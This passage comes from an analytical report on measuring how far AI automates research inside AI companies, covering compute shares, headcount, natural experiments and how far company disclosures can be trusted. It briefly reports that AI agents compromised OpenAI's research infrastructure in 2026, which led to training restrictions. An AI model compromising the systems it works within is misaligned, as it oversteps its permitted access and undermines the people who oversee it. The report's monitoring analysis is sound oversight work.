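| Compute's share of research spending (capital share) | High | Moderate |
| Yearly fall in compute needed for a fixed score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |

Compute distribution is the most useful of these for measuring research inference. Chan and colleagues recommend comparing inference for internal research with inference for customers. If both double, the company may just have grown, but if only internal research inference doubles, AI is probably doing more of the research. The internal share can also rise because customer demand falls.

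Headcount is harder to interpret. A company might need fewer researchers as AI takes over their work, but Chan and colleagues point out that people can become more valuable while some tasks still require them. A company could therefore hire more researchers until full automation. Outsiders can estimate total staff numbers from public profiles, but those totals also include sales, legal and product staff who do no research.

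Capital share is the easiest measure to calculate from existing accounts, but it can also rise for reasons unrelated to automation. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on research compute and $1 billion on everything else, for a capital share of 75%. If it then doubles its compute spending to pay for a larger training run, the share rises to 86% even though AI does no more of the research.

For the fourth metric, Chan and colleagues note that a company might have to train extra models just to measure efficiency accurately. They suggest reducing the cost by measuring only improvements made after pretraining, though this would miss gains in pretraining.

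### Shortages and pauses

Unplanned events sometimes change one input much more than the others. In July and August 2026, OpenAI restricted some of its training after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Staff numbers presumably changed little, so the episode could in principle show how research proceeds with less compute.

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. The compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply. On 7 August, early signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities led to further restrictions on that model. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by another 59.2%. A 17.2% rise in the allocation to other models offset about 85% of that decline.

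These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in those workloads, and that total use fell by only about 2%. The August restrictions therefore moved compute from one use to another, so we can't learn from them what happens when researchers have less of it. They do show that restricting one model doesn't necessarily slow research overall.

The July shutdown is closer to a real test, but OpenAI hasn't published how much progress its researchers made during it. They had to rebuild their workflows, and most of the Astra compute used between 20 July and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements. A fall in discoveries could have come from any of these changes. Experiments from before the shutdown could also have led to discoveries during it, which would hide the effect of having less compute. OpenAI could get better evidence by comparing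 teams that lost compute with similar teams that kept it, for several months before and after the cut.

Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether software advances come mostly from companies with a lot of compute or repeatedly from the same researchers. If companies with few chips found as many advances per researcher as those with many, compute would look less important.

However, a company with few chips can copy published methods or train on the outputs of better models, and its own advances may depend on experiments that others paid for. It also has more reason to look for savings, and it may attract different researchers. Counting only original advances would remove part of this bias. Unexpected delays at data centres might provide a cleaner comparison, since a late grid connection has little to do with the quality of a company's researchers. A company could compare its progress before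 and after such a delay, provided it could not rent chips elsewhere.

### Whether outsiders can trust the figures

Almost all data on automation inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves. Toner and colleagues describe these disclosures as patchy and warn that companies may choose what to share to attract investment. Chan and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that companies may understate automation because they fear government intervention. Readers therefore can't correct for self-interest by always adjusting figures in the same direction.

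Companies also take part in the policy debate that their data inform. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI published its measurements at the same time as its chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. The company's part in the debate is a good reason for someone else to check the measurements, though it doesn't make them wrong.

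Outsiders can confirm a company's total spending from audited accounts and use satellite images of its data centres to narrow the plausible range for its total compute. But to check how the company divides its chips between experiments and inference, an auditor would need access to its computing records. Chan and colleagues also suggest that companies hire outside organisations to collect data with a standard procedure, for example through staff surveys.

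Some of these figures could help competitors, so Chan and colleagues propose that companies report them to governments in confidence, possibly for publication as industry totals. Totals protect secrets but can hide the most important case, a sharp speedup at a single company. If one of five equally large companies triples its rate of progress and the others don't change, the average rises only 1.4-fold.

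Legal requirements could have unwanted effects too. According to Toner and colleagues, Georgetown workshop participants with government experience said that AI companies were already willing to share information informally. Strict reporting rules might lead company lawyers to restrict these exchanges. The report suggests giving the government details and the public a general account, and protecting employees who report serious concerns.

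Better disclosure may still not give much warning. Toner and colleagues conclude that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. One reason is that evidence on the hardest work, such as setting the direction of research, may not appear until shortly before full automation. A company could also use its best models internally for a long time before releasing them, so an acceleration could begin out of public view. They therefore recommend tracking the gap between the models a company uses and those it sells.

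A small change in a published figure can also mean a large change in the possible speedup. By Amdahl's law, if the share of research work that AI does almost instantly rises from 95% to 99%, the maximum overall speedup rises from 20-fold to 100-fold. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that automating the last bottleneck might greatly accelerate progress while barely changing the metrics. Regular reporting is therefore better at detecting an acceleration that has started than at ruling out a future one.

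### What each result would show

In the table, "fast" means that software improvements alone could sustain an acceleration, and "slow" means that compute or another scarce input would soon limit it. Each piece of evidence is rated for strength on the assumption that outsiders have checked the data.

| Observation | View it favours | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Teams with ten times the labour and normal compute find several times as many improvements that also work in large runs | Fast | Strong |
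| Extra labour adds little by itself but a lot when compute also rises | Slow | Strong for the range tested |
| A model five index points better more than doubles completed research, with staff and chips fixed | Fast | Strong if the return to research is near 1 |
| New methods save as much compute in small training runs as in large ones | Fast | Moderate, because ideas could still become harder to find |
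| Savings grow with scale even when teams aim for a fixed budget | Slow | Moderate to strong |
| Agents stop improving an algorithm, and more compute doesn't help | Slow | Weak, because a better model might continue |
| AI originates most of the large advances a company adopts | Fast | Moderate, because the advances could still come slowly |
| Research inference takes half of research spending | Fast | Moderate, because companies may overspend |
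| Research inference's share grows 100-fold from an unknown level | Fast | Very weak |
| Managers expect little from extra researchers without extra chips | Slow | Weak |
| Companies with few chips keep pace with the leaders | Fast | Weak, unless their advances are original |
| Compute moves to other models when a company restricts one | Neither | None |
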